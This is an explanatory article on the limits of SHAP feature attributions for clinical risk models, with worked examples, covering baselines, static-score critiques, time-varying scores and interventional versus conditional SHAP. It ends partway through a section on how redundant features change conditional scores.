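# Limits of SHAP feature attributions as clinical explanations

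## What does a SHAP value say about a patient's predicted risk?

A clinical risk model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death in hospital, from a patient's data. Older models are simple. SOFA, which intensive care units use to grade organ failure, adds up points for six organ systems, and a doctor can check the sum by hand. Newer models learn from thousands of past records and combine dozens of inputs in ways too complex for a person to follow. They give the doctor a percentage without the reasons for it. A typical one, from *Association between clinical characteristics within 6 h of ICU admission* (2026), uses data from the first six hours in intensive care to estimate the risk of death within 30 days for sepsis patients with weakened immune systems.

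SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a model's prediction for one patient by splitting it into a number for each feature, called a SHAP value. A feature is an input to the model, such as age, a laboratory value or a drug given. SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning a separate method that explains predictions after training, without changing the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such methods with models that are transparent by design, such as logistic regression or a small decision tree, whose coefficients or branches are themselves the explanation.

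SHAP is a feature attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe feature attribution as the narrow problem of breaking one prediction into a contribution per feature. LIME, a related method, fits a simple linear model to the risk model's behaviour around one patient and presents the coefficients as the explanation. For scans, the usual counterpart is a heatmap. Grad-CAM, which shades the regions of an image that most influenced the output, is among the most common explanation methods in the studies reviewed in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

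### Origins and use

SHAP's mathematics comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to value each player in a game where people gain by cooperating. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls this value "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". It can be used to divide a joint profit among partners who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the profit. Other researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to predictions, but Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one form, and that within this form only Shapley's division has a certain set of desirable properties. They named the result SHAP.

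The use of SHAP varies by specialty. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, of which 64 reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. In surgery, Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, found that only 56 of 190 studies explained their models, 26 of them with SHAP, but their search ended in June 2023 and use has grown since. Among the lifestyle and health models in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies with a dedicated explanation method used SHAP, with a marked rise in 2025. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, and all 13 that had explanation tools used SHAP.

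Practice differs in other fields. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counts 61 of 121 studies that used an explanation method, but only nine used SHAP, and most gave a plain ranking of features instead. For chronic kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* lists 16 of 169 studies with any explanation, seven of them with SHAP. So SHAP is often the default among researchers who explain a model of tabular patient data, but many researchers don't explain their models at all.

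### Two features, two orders

An invented model predicts death in hospital from two features, blood urea and urine output. Failing kidneys tend to raise urea and lower urine output. The model's average prediction is 10% when it has neither value for a patient. For a patient with high urea and low urine output, it predicts 18% if only the urea is known, 14% if only the urine output is known, and 30% if both are known. The 30% is the prediction that needs explaining.

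The patient's predicted risk is 30%, which is 20 percentage points above the starting figure of 10%. Urea's share of that increase depends on whether it comes before or after urine output. Urea raises the output by 8 points (from 10% to 18%) if it comes first, and by 16 points (from 14% to 30%) if it comes second. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's method averages the two increases.

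| Order in which the values become known | Step for urea | Step for urine output |
|---|---|---|
| Urea, then urine output | 10% to 18%: +8 | 18% to 30%: +12 |
| Urine output, then urea | 14% to 30%: +16 | 10% to 14%: +4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +12 | +8 |

The two SHAP values add up to 20 points, exactly the gap between 10% and 30%.

The 12 and the 8 can also be worked out from the effect of each feature alone. High urea alone adds 8 points and low urine output alone adds 4. Together they add 20, so 8 points appear only when both are present. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Shapley's method splits these 8 points equally, so urea gets 8 + 4 and urine output gets 4 + 4. A reader who sees only +12 and +8 cannot tell that two-fifths of the rise came from the combination.

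For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, and $F$ is the set of all $|F|$ features. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ joins the group. The sum $\Sigma$ runs over every such group. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

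In the example, the two groups that leave out urea are the empty group and the group with urine output alone. Each gets a weight of ½, so the formula gives ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 12. With three features, there are four groups, with weights of ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓.

### The baseline and the background data

The starting figure of 10% is the baseline. Everything in a SHAP explanation counts from there, so it matters what it is.

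Most models cannot run with a value missing, so the software replaces each value it treats as unknown with values from a set of reference patients, called the background data. Suppose there are 100 of them. To find the output with only urea known, the software makes 100 copies of our patient's record, keeps the high urea in each, and fills in the urine output of a different reference patient each time. It runs the model on all 100 copies and averages the results, which gives the 18%. To get the baseline, it replaces both values, which is the same as running the model on the reference patients themselves. The baseline is therefore the model's average output over the background data. This can differ from its output for a patient with average values, because these models are rarely linear.

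*Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) reduced its whole dataset to 100 representative points to use as reference patients, because computing power was limited. A different set of reference patients would have given different SHAP values for the same prediction.

Borrowing values at random can also pair a urea level with a urine output that rarely occurs with it. The alternative is to average only over patients who share the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this second way and then, to make the calculation manageable, offered the first as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which urea and urine output are not.

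### Why average over every order?

Averaging looks like a compromise, and one could imagine simpler rules. The case for it is a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that one would want from a set of scores:

- The scores and the baseline add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy; the more common name is additivity.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero (missingness).
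- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall (consistency).

Once $v$ is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only rule for additive scores that has all of them.

Consistency is the least obvious of these, and it rules out an older shortcut for decision trees. The shortcut follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its own split, which amounts to using only one order. If the tree in our example split on urea first, the shortcut would give urea 8 points and urine output 12, and the ranking would flip. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that the shortcut gives too little credit to splits near the top of a tree, and that a feature's score can fall when the model is changed to rely on it more. Lundberg and colleagues also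 collected people's own explanations of 12 scenarios with simple models. Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all 12, though these were toy cases, far simpler than a hospital model.

The theorem determines how to divide the total only after someone has defined $v$, which includes choosing the reference patients and how to fill in an unknown value.

### How software computes the values

The SHAP formula includes every possible group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. A model with 11 features has 2,048 groups. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model with 79 features to predict death over twenty years of follow-up. That model has about 6 × 10²³ groups, far too many to try one by one.

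KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and avoids the problem by sampling only some of the groups. It calculates the average output for each sampled group, filling in the unknown features with values from the background data. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features were known, and the coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights so that the regression recovers the Shapley values. Very small and very large groups get the most weight because they show a feature's effect on its own or when it is added last. With 11 features, a group of one has 126 times the weight of a group of five.

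KernelSHAP can be slow because it runs the model on every reference patient for each group of features it samples. Its scores can also differ slightly between runs that sample different groups. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods of this type would need almost two days of processor time to produce stable scores.

TreeSHAP, from the same 2019 work, is exact and much faster, but it only handles models made of decision trees. This restriction matters less in medicine because such models are common there. Boosted trees, which add up hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, were the main model in 44 of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed. Each path through a tree uses only a few features, so the algorithm can track all the groups of features in one pass down the tree. At each split, it follows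 the branch that matches the patient's value if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way. The work grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For the 79-feature mortality model, which had 6,765 trees with a depth of at most four, that is under two million units of work per patient. TreeSHAP can also fill in unknown features with values from background data, as KernelSHAP does.

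### Reading the plots

Researchers usually plot SHAP values, and two plots are standard. A waterfall plot is a local explanation, meaning it covers one patient's prediction. According to SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot*, the plot starts at the bottom with the baseline. Each row above it shows a feature, the patient's value for it, and a bar for how much it raises (red) or lowers (blue) the total. The largest bars are at the top, where the total reaches the model's prediction. By default, the plot has ten rows and combines the smallest contributions.

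For our patient, the plot would start at 10%, rise 8 points to 18% for urine output, then rise 12 points to 30% for urea. The 18% is only a running total, not the model's average output when only urine output is known, which was 14%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model on 1,189 records from a public heart disease dataset and plotted the SHAP explanation for one person, Patient 22. Chest pain type lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14, and all the features together lowered it by 0.1915, or about 19 percentage points. They also describe this as a risk about 36% lower than that of the "average" patient. Both figures are right, and together they imply a baseline near 53%. That baseline comes from the dataset, and few clinics see heart disease in half their patients. A patient whose plot shows blue (risk-lowering) bars and a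 total well below the baseline may therefore still be at high risk by ordinary standards.

Readers also need to check the units. For classifiers made with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, SHAP software plots log-odds rather than percentages by default. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise in predicted risk from 10% to 30% is an increase of 1.35 in log-odds, from −2.20 to −0.85.

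The other standard picture is a global explanation, which summarises the model over many patients. The simplest version is a bar chart showing the average size of each feature's SHAP values across a dataset, ignoring plus and minus signs. If urea adds 12 points to one patient's predicted risk and subtracts 12 from another's, its bar for those two patients has a length of 12. The bar shows how much urea changes the predictions on average, but not whether it raises or lowers them.

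A beeswarm plot shows the direction of each effect, which the bar chart omits. Each feature has a row with one dot per patient, positioned by that patient's SHAP value and coloured by whether the feature itself was high or low. In mortality data from 14,407 people in the United States, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests, meaning that these measurements barely affected most people's predictions but sharply raised a few. Such a feature ranks low in the bar chart but can still dominate the explanation for a particular patient.

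Mazza and colleagues found that the sepsis studies mostly used their explanation methods to rank features across all patients, and seldom to explain one patient's risk in a way a clinician could act on. The figures on SHAP's popularity therefore don't show how often it is used to explain an individual patient's risk.

### What +12 means

For our patient, a SHAP value of +12 for urea means that learning the patient's urea raised this model's output by 12 percentage points, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features and starting from a baseline of 10% in these reference patients. Another model with the same accuracy could split the rise differently among the features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) warn in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the meaning of such explanations is often not what people intuitively expect.

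A SHAP value describes the model. It is not evidence that urea causes death or that the prediction is correct. The term "local accuracy" is misleading here because it means only that the scores add up to the model's output. The scores would still be +12 and +8 if the patient's real risk were 60%.

The +12 also doesn't measure how far the prediction would fall if urea were ordinary and everything else stayed the same. In the example, it would fall 16 points, from 30% to 14%. The difference between a feature's SHAP value and the effect of changing that feature alone can be larger. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a worked example in the software's documentation, uses an imaginary shipwreck in which all women and children survive and all men die. For a young boy, the baseline is 0.76 and the model's output is 1. Being young scores +0.385 and being male scores −0.145, but the model's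 output for a child is 1 regardless of sex. The −0.145 comes entirely from the order in which SHAP adds his sex before his age.

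## Do SHAP scores stay the same from patient to patient and from hour to hour?

Critics often complain that SHAP scores are static. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, call them "typically static, not grounded in clinical knowledge, and difficult to interpret". Their system predicts death in hospital for patients with acute heart failure and turns the SHAP scores into a written explanation. Whether the complaint is fair depends on whether "static" means that every patient gets the same scores, that the scores ignore how a patient is changing, or that the reader has no way to question a SHAP plot.

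### Where the complaint comes from

Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite five works for that sentence. The closest match is *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), a survey of the open problems named in 58 earlier papers. Saeed and Omlin write that most explanations of AI systems are "typically static and carry one message per explanation". They are describing AI explanations in general, including heatmaps, rules and text, rather than SHAP in particular. They propose making explanations interactive, so that users can explore the system and ask follow-up questions. The remark predates their survey and comes from research on human-computer interaction. It concerns how people receive an explanation and is not based on measurements of SHAP scores.

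In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a list of 27 open problems, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) warn that the results of LIME and SHAP can change with the range over which the software varies the inputs. They also call users "passive recipients" of explanations and note that researchers have barely tested what people do with them.

Judging by their subjects, the other three works are more relevant to the other two complaints in the sentence, about medical knowledge and ease of interpretation. Kaur and colleagues (2022) apply a theory of how people make sense of things. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2025) discuss ontologies, which are formal maps of concepts and their relations. Lee and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn SHAP scores into text for intensive care.

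Chandrasekaran and colleagues seem to be referring to the display too, since elsewhere they object to "static feature-attribution visualizations". In their tests, the scores themselves changed when the inputs changed slightly. The overlap between the old and new sets of top features averaged 0.75, where 1 would mean identical sets.

### Scores for one patient, rankings for all

SHAP values differ between patients, and can differ even when two patients have the same value for a feature. The invented model in the previous section predicted a 30% risk of death for a patient with high urea and low urine output, and urea's SHAP value was +12 points. Suppose a second patient has the same urea but a normal urine output. The model predicts a 15% risk for this patient, and its average output is 9% when only the normal urine output is known. The baseline is still 10%, and the average output when only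 the urea is known is still 18%. Urea's SHAP value for this patient is ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (15 − 9) = +7 points.

| Patient | Urea | Urine output | Sum of scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urea, low urine output | +12 | +8 | +20 | 30% |
| High urea, normal urine output | +7 | −2 | +5 | 15% |

The urea is identical, and its score falls from 12 to 7 because the combination with low urine output is gone.

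A global SHAP ranking is the same for every patient because it uses only the average size of each feature's scores. Suppose 5 patients in 100 receive a certain drug, which scores +1.52 in log-odds for those five and −0.08 for the other 95. The average size of its scores is (5 × 1.52 + 95 × 0.08) / 100, or about 0.15. A feature that moves every patient's prediction by 0.2 would rank above the drug, even though the drug may have the largest score for the five patients who receive it.

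This happens in real data. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), co-written by SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, compared the usual average with other ways of ranking features. One model used US census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average score but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average score (0.43 against 0.73) but made the top three for 34%.

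Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of the risk of death trained on a national health survey. Red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range between their lowest and highest scores. When they ignored the top and bottom 5% of scores, only the white cell count still ranked highly. A few unusual people probably explain the wide range for red cells, while white cells matter for a larger group, a difference the average score alone would not show.

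Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work. Seven of them returned to try four rankings side by side and became less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the developers' first answers had relied on a handful of top features. One developer followed an unexpected ranking to a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) below 20, which is hardly realistic and suggested missing or mistyped data. Seven people is a small sample, and they were developers rather than doctors.

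The complaint that every patient gets the same scores is therefore true only of rankings, not of SHAP values. It may still describe what many clinicians have seen, because the sepsis studies in Mazza and colleagues' review mostly showed rankings. A doctor who knows SHAP only from journal articles may never have seen an explanation for a single patient.

### When a value always gets the same score

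There is one kind of model for which a feature's score really is fixed once its value is known. An additive model is a sum of terms, each depending on one feature only. Logistic regression without interaction terms is the most familiar example in medicine, with log-odds as its output. Such a model has the form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $g_j(x_j)$ is the term for feature $j$.

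Suppose the software fills in unknown features from the background data, without regard to the known ones. Each known feature then contributes its own term, and each unknown feature contributes the average of its term over the reference patients, written $\bar g_j$. When feature $i$ joins a group $S$ of known features, every other term stays as it was, so

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i$$

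The right-hand side does not depend on $S$. Shapley's formula averages this difference over all groups, and the average of identical numbers is that number. The SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i$$

which involves nothing about the patient except feature $i$.

If a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds for each year of age, and the reference patients have a mean age of 70, the SHAP score for age in an 80-year-old is 0.04 × (80 − 70) = +0.4. The score is the same for every 80-year-old, whether they came in for a minor operation or with septic shock.

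The scores are equal only on the log-odds scale. If one 80-year-old has a predicted risk of 5% and another has a predicted risk of 60%, removing 0.4 from the log-odds lowers the first patient's risk to about 3.4% and the second's to about 50%. The same bar on the plot therefore represents less than 2 percentage points for one patient and about 10 for the other. If the software explained the percentages instead, the two patients would generally get different scores for age, because converting log-odds to percentages makes each feature's effect depend on the other features.

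The result also depends on how the software fills in unknown values. If it averages only over reference patients who share the known values, learning that a patient is 80 also changes the expected values of other features, such as kidney function and blood pressure. The terms for those features then no longer cancel out of the age score, so two 80-year-olds can get different scores for age even from an additive model.

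The equal scores describe the model accurately, because it treats age the same way for everyone. A doctor who believes that age matters more in septic shock disagrees with the model and would need one that includes an interaction between age and shock. SHAP would then give the two patients different scores for age, as it did with urea. For a plain additive model, SHAP adds little to the list of coefficients except that it measures each value relative to the average of the reference patients.

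Boosted trees are usually not additive. They are additive if every tree makes only one split, because each tree then depends on one feature. When deeper trees combine features, the fixed-score result no longer applies.

### The snapshot problem

The complaint is stronger when it concerns change over time. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level usually means that the kidneys are failing. One patient's creatinine rose from 1.0 mg/dL yesterday to 1.8 today, while another's fell from 3.0 to 1.8. Most doctors would worry more about the first patient. A model that uses only the current creatinine value, with no other information about creatinine, gives both patients the same risk if they are otherwise alike.

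SHAP must give two patients with identical inputs the same scores, because it works only from the model's outputs, and identical inputs produce identical outputs. No other method that explains the model from the same inputs could tell the two patients apart.

Developers can fix this by adding the change in creatinine as a feature. Suppose an additive model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each mg/dL of current creatinine and 0.6 for each mg/dL of change since yesterday. The reference patients have a mean creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL and a mean change of zero.

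| Patient | Creatinine now | Change | Score for level | Score for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.48 |
| Falling from 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | +0.25 | −0.72 |

The current level still adds 0.25 to both patients' scores. The change now adds 1.2 more in log-odds for the first patient than for the second, which makes the first patient's odds of death about 3.3 times the second's. The SHAP method is the same as before, and only the inputs are different.

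Much of a patient's history can be lost before SHAP runs, as in the heart failure model of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Its 18 clinical features are age and measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care, most of them summarized as a lowest, highest or mean value. For the anion gap, a sign of acid building up in the blood, the model uses the lowest and highest readings. A patient whose gap climbs from 12 to 20 therefore has the same two inputs as one whose gap falls from 20 to 12. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, is recorded only as yes or no, so a patient who is coming off the drug has the same input for it as one who needs more every hour.

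The SHAP values also stay fixed after the 24-hour window, because the developers designed the model to make one early prediction. A patient may be much better or much worse on day three, but none of these inputs comes from that day, so neither the prediction nor its SHAP values change.

A hospital could put a graph of the past week's creatinine next to the waterfall plot, so that doctors could see whether the level was rising or falling. But the prediction would still not be based on that trend, and a reader could easily assume that it was.

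### Recalculating through the stay

If a model accepts new measurements every hour, the software can recalculate the prediction and its SHAP scores every hour. Researchers have built intensive care models that update this way. Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues (2020) used high-frequency patient records for "dynamic and explainable" predictions of mortality, and Britsch and colleagues (2025) developed an interpretable algorithm for 48-hour mortality that follows the patient during the stay. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite both papers on the value of accurate risk estimates, not as an answer to the complaint about static scores.

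Repeated scores have a convenient property that follows from additivity. If the baseline stays the same, the changes in the scores between two hours add up exactly to the change in the prediction:

$$f(x_{\text{later}}) - f(x_{\text{earlier}}) = \sum_i \left[\phi_i^{\text{later}} - \phi_i^{\text{earlier}}\right]$$

A doctor can use this to see how the model's rise in risk since the morning divides among the features.

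However, the changes are easy to misread. Suppose the two rows of the urea table describe one patient at two times. In the evening, the urea is high, the urine output is normal, and the predicted risk is 15%. Overnight, the urine output drops, the urea stays the same, and the risk rises to 30%. Urine output's score rises from −2 to +8, and urea's score rises from +7 to +12. A third of the 15-point increase in risk is therefore attributed to urea, although the urea did not change. Someone watching only the bars could conclude that the urea level had risen.

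The baseline can change too. Developers might compare patients on day three with other patients on day three, who tend to be sicker than new arrivals because the healthier ones have already left. If the baseline is 10% on admission and 14% on day three, the scores for a patient whose predicted risk stays at 20% add up to +10 percentage points on admission and +6 on day three. The smaller total would look like an improvement, even though the predicted risk is the same.

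Some models take the whole series of measurements as input, and SHAP can then score each measurement at each hour. With 18 features over 24 hours, there are 432 scores, far too many to read in a bar chart. TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP are variants for this kind of data. TimeSHAP can score whole points in time as well as features, and WindowSHAP groups neighbouring points into windows. Six-hour windows would reduce the 432 scores to 72, but they would not show when within the six hours something happened.

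Even then, SHAP may split a trend across several scores. Suppose a model takes yesterday's and today's creatinine as separate inputs and responds only to the difference, again at 0.6 per mg/dL. Both inputs have a mean of 1.3 in the reference patients. For the patient who went from 1.0 to 1.8, today's value scores 0.6 × (1.8 − 1.3) = +0.30, and yesterday's scores −0.6 × (1.0 − 1.3) = +0.18. The total is +0.48, as before, but the plot now has a red bar for yesterday's creatinine of 1.0, which is a normal result. That score is correct, because a lower starting point makes the rise steeper, but a doctor would have to work this out from two bars. A single feature called "change since yesterday" would have made the rise obvious.

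Longo and colleagues say that attributions for several signals over time can be much harder to understand than those for a picture. They describe one approach that calculates the explanation on the time series and then translates it into a form people find easier to interpret. Saeed and Omlin, however, report an improvement in a medical example, Doctor XAI, which explains the predictions of Doctor AI, a model that works from a patient's sequence of visits. Its explanations improved when they used both the order of events and a medical ontology, so the improvement can't be credited to the order of events alone.

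### Questions the plot leaves open

Saeed and Omlin meant "static" in the remaining sense. A waterfall plot shows every reader the same information, and a doctor who wants to know more can't ask follow-up questions.

Some follow-up questions are easy for a computer to answer. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would alter the prediction. SHAP values do not provide this, as the urea example showed, but the software could run the model again with the new blood pressure and show the result, so the limit here is in the display. The new prediction still needs careful interpretation, because changing one measurement alone can describe a patient who is very unlikely to exist.

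Other questions need information from outside the model, so an interactive plot that only reran the model could not answer them. The patient's record shows whether the creatinine is rising, even if the inputs don't. The urea may be high because of a condition that nobody has diagnosed yet. It takes validation studies to find out how well the model works for patients like this one.

Saeed and Omlin collect several proposals for making explanations interactive. Users could ask questions instead of receiving a long report. They could mark an explanation as redundant or ask for more, and the system could take account of what it had already explained to them. Longo and colleagues also suggest letting people refine explanations and choose how much detail they get. Both papers are research agendas, and neither tests such a system with clinicians.

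Interaction also takes time. The developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed saw value in comparing several rankings but worried about how long it would take, and one admitted that it would be easy not to look when under time pressure. Doctors on a busy ward are unlikely to have more time for this than the developers did.

Explanations that use text instead of a plot can be static too. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe their own written explanations this way, and say an important next step is a system that clinicians can have a conversation with.

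## Why can two correct SHAP calculations explain the same patient differently?

SHAP software has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown, and Shapley's formula has no rule for choosing those values. Two analysts who choose different values can get different scores for the same prediction from the same model, without either making a mistake.

There are three main ways to choose the values:

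- Use one fixed reference value for each feature, such as its average or zero.
- Take values from randomly chosen reference patients, whatever this patient's known values are. This is interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal.
- Take values only from reference patients who match this patient on the known features. This is conditional SHAP, also called observational. It preserves the correlations between features.

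*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) also describes versions of SHAP that draw each missing value from a different patient, or that use only reference patients with a chosen level of predicted risk. The study tested eight variants with people reviewing risk cases.

### Urea and creatinine

Failing kidneys raise both urea and creatinine. Suppose the two rise together so exactly that either value can be calculated from the other. Suppose also that a model receives both but uses only urea. Its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 30% for a patient whose urea and creatinine are both high.

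| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Urea | 30% | 30% |
| Creatinine | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The two versions differ only when creatinine is known and urea is not. Interventional SHAP fills in urea values from random reference patients, and the average stays at 10%. Conditional SHAP uses only patients with the same high creatinine, who all have high urea too, so the average is 30%.

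Creatinine's interventional score is therefore ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 30) = 0, and urea gets all 20 points. Creatinine's conditional score is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 30) = +10, and urea also gets +10. Both pairs add up to 20, as they should.

Now suppose the developers retrain the model and it happens to use creatinine instead of urea. Every real patient still gets the same prediction. The interventional scores swap, to 0 for urea and +20 for creatinine, while the conditional scores stay at +10 each. For a third model that averages the contributions of the two tests, both calculations would give each test +10. Interventional scores therefore depend on which input the model uses, even when the choice doesn't change any real patient's prediction.

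*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for two perfectly correlated features and a simple class of models. Changing such a model's output only for feature combinations that never occur, such as high urea with normal creatinine, can change its interventional scores without changing any real prediction.

### Which version is right?

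The urea example is a medical version of one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who argue for interventional SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat the model as a system with inputs and an output. Changing the creatinine value doesn't change the output, so creatinine should score zero. How urea and creatinine are related in the body doesn't matter, because changing one input to the model doesn't change the others.

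Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as a conditional calculation but used the interventional one as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional calculation was the right method, and that researchers who replaced it with better conditional estimates were making SHAP worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in medical data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a patient's sex could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses it.

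Sundararajan and Najmi also corrected the theorem behind SHAP. The three properties that Lundberg and Lee list do not single out Shapley's formula, because a rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order also has all three. The theorem also needs symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that even with symmetry, the claim of uniqueness is meaningless because there are many ways to fill in unknown features.

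The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on patients who could not exist. Suppose a model uses height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. Interventional SHAP will sometimes keep a patient's height and body mass index but replace their weight with that of someone twice as heavy. No such record appeared in the training data, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the scores. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected the interventional version for risk management because it can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

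*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP needs a second model of how the features relate to one another, and interventional SHAP depends on how the model being explained behaves on impossible records. The paper cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this dependence on impossible records by building a model that discriminates against real people but not on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanation looks fair.

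SHAP's developers, Lundberg and Lee, reply that both versions are useful, for different purposes. They and their colleagues tested this on three kinds of data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020).

The first was a linear model of five-year mortality, based on a US health survey of 25,535 people. It used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit, because it correlates with features the model does use, and gave the other features less. According to Chen and colleagues, conditional SHAP can therefore reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

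The second was a model of loan defaults. Chen and colleagues changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further when they used the interventional scores to choose which features to change.

The third test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 than the interventional scores did. The model was a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and it had left out some genes that mattered. With a type of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional scores identified more of the 40 than before, so some of the conditional scores' advantage came from the choice of model.

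Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional SHAP is the better choice for most explanations, because the goal is usually to explain the model. That seems right for a doctor who asks why the software put this patient at 30%. But a creatinine score of zero in a patient with failing kidneys will look like a mistake to many doctors, and it would be wrong to read it as "creatinine doesn't matter". A doctor who sees the conditional score of +10 for creatinine, on the other hand, may wrongly think the model would respond to a corrected creatinine result.

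Neither version shows what would happen to the patient if a treatment lowered the urea. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that accounts for which features affect which others in the real world. If kidney function affects both urea and creatinine, and neither affects the other, this version gives the same result as interventional SHAP in the example, because fixing the creatinine would leave the urea unchanged. If one did affect the other, the two versions could give different results. But someone has to supply the causal relations, which are often uncertain in a very sick patient.

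### What the software computes

A SHAP program's name is not enough to identify which version it uses. KernelSHAP is interventional in practice, and so is TreeSHAP when it uses background data. TreeSHAP's other mode, which weights each tree's branches by the number of training patients who reached them, is harder to classify.

Kumar and colleagues classify this mode as conditional, but it would not give the +10 and +10 of the urea example. Creatinine would score zero because a tree that never splits on it contains no information about it. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg told them that this mode assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution can differ from the one in the patients.

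A clinical paper that reports only that it "used SHAP" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its scores. When features are strongly correlated, even specifying TreeSHAP is not enough.

### An extra blood test can change the ranking

Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes, even when the added features are redundant. In the earlier example with urea and urine output, the model's average prediction was 10% with neither value known, 18% with urea, 14% with urine output and 30% with both. If these are conditional averages, the scores are +12 percentage points for urea and +8 for urine output.

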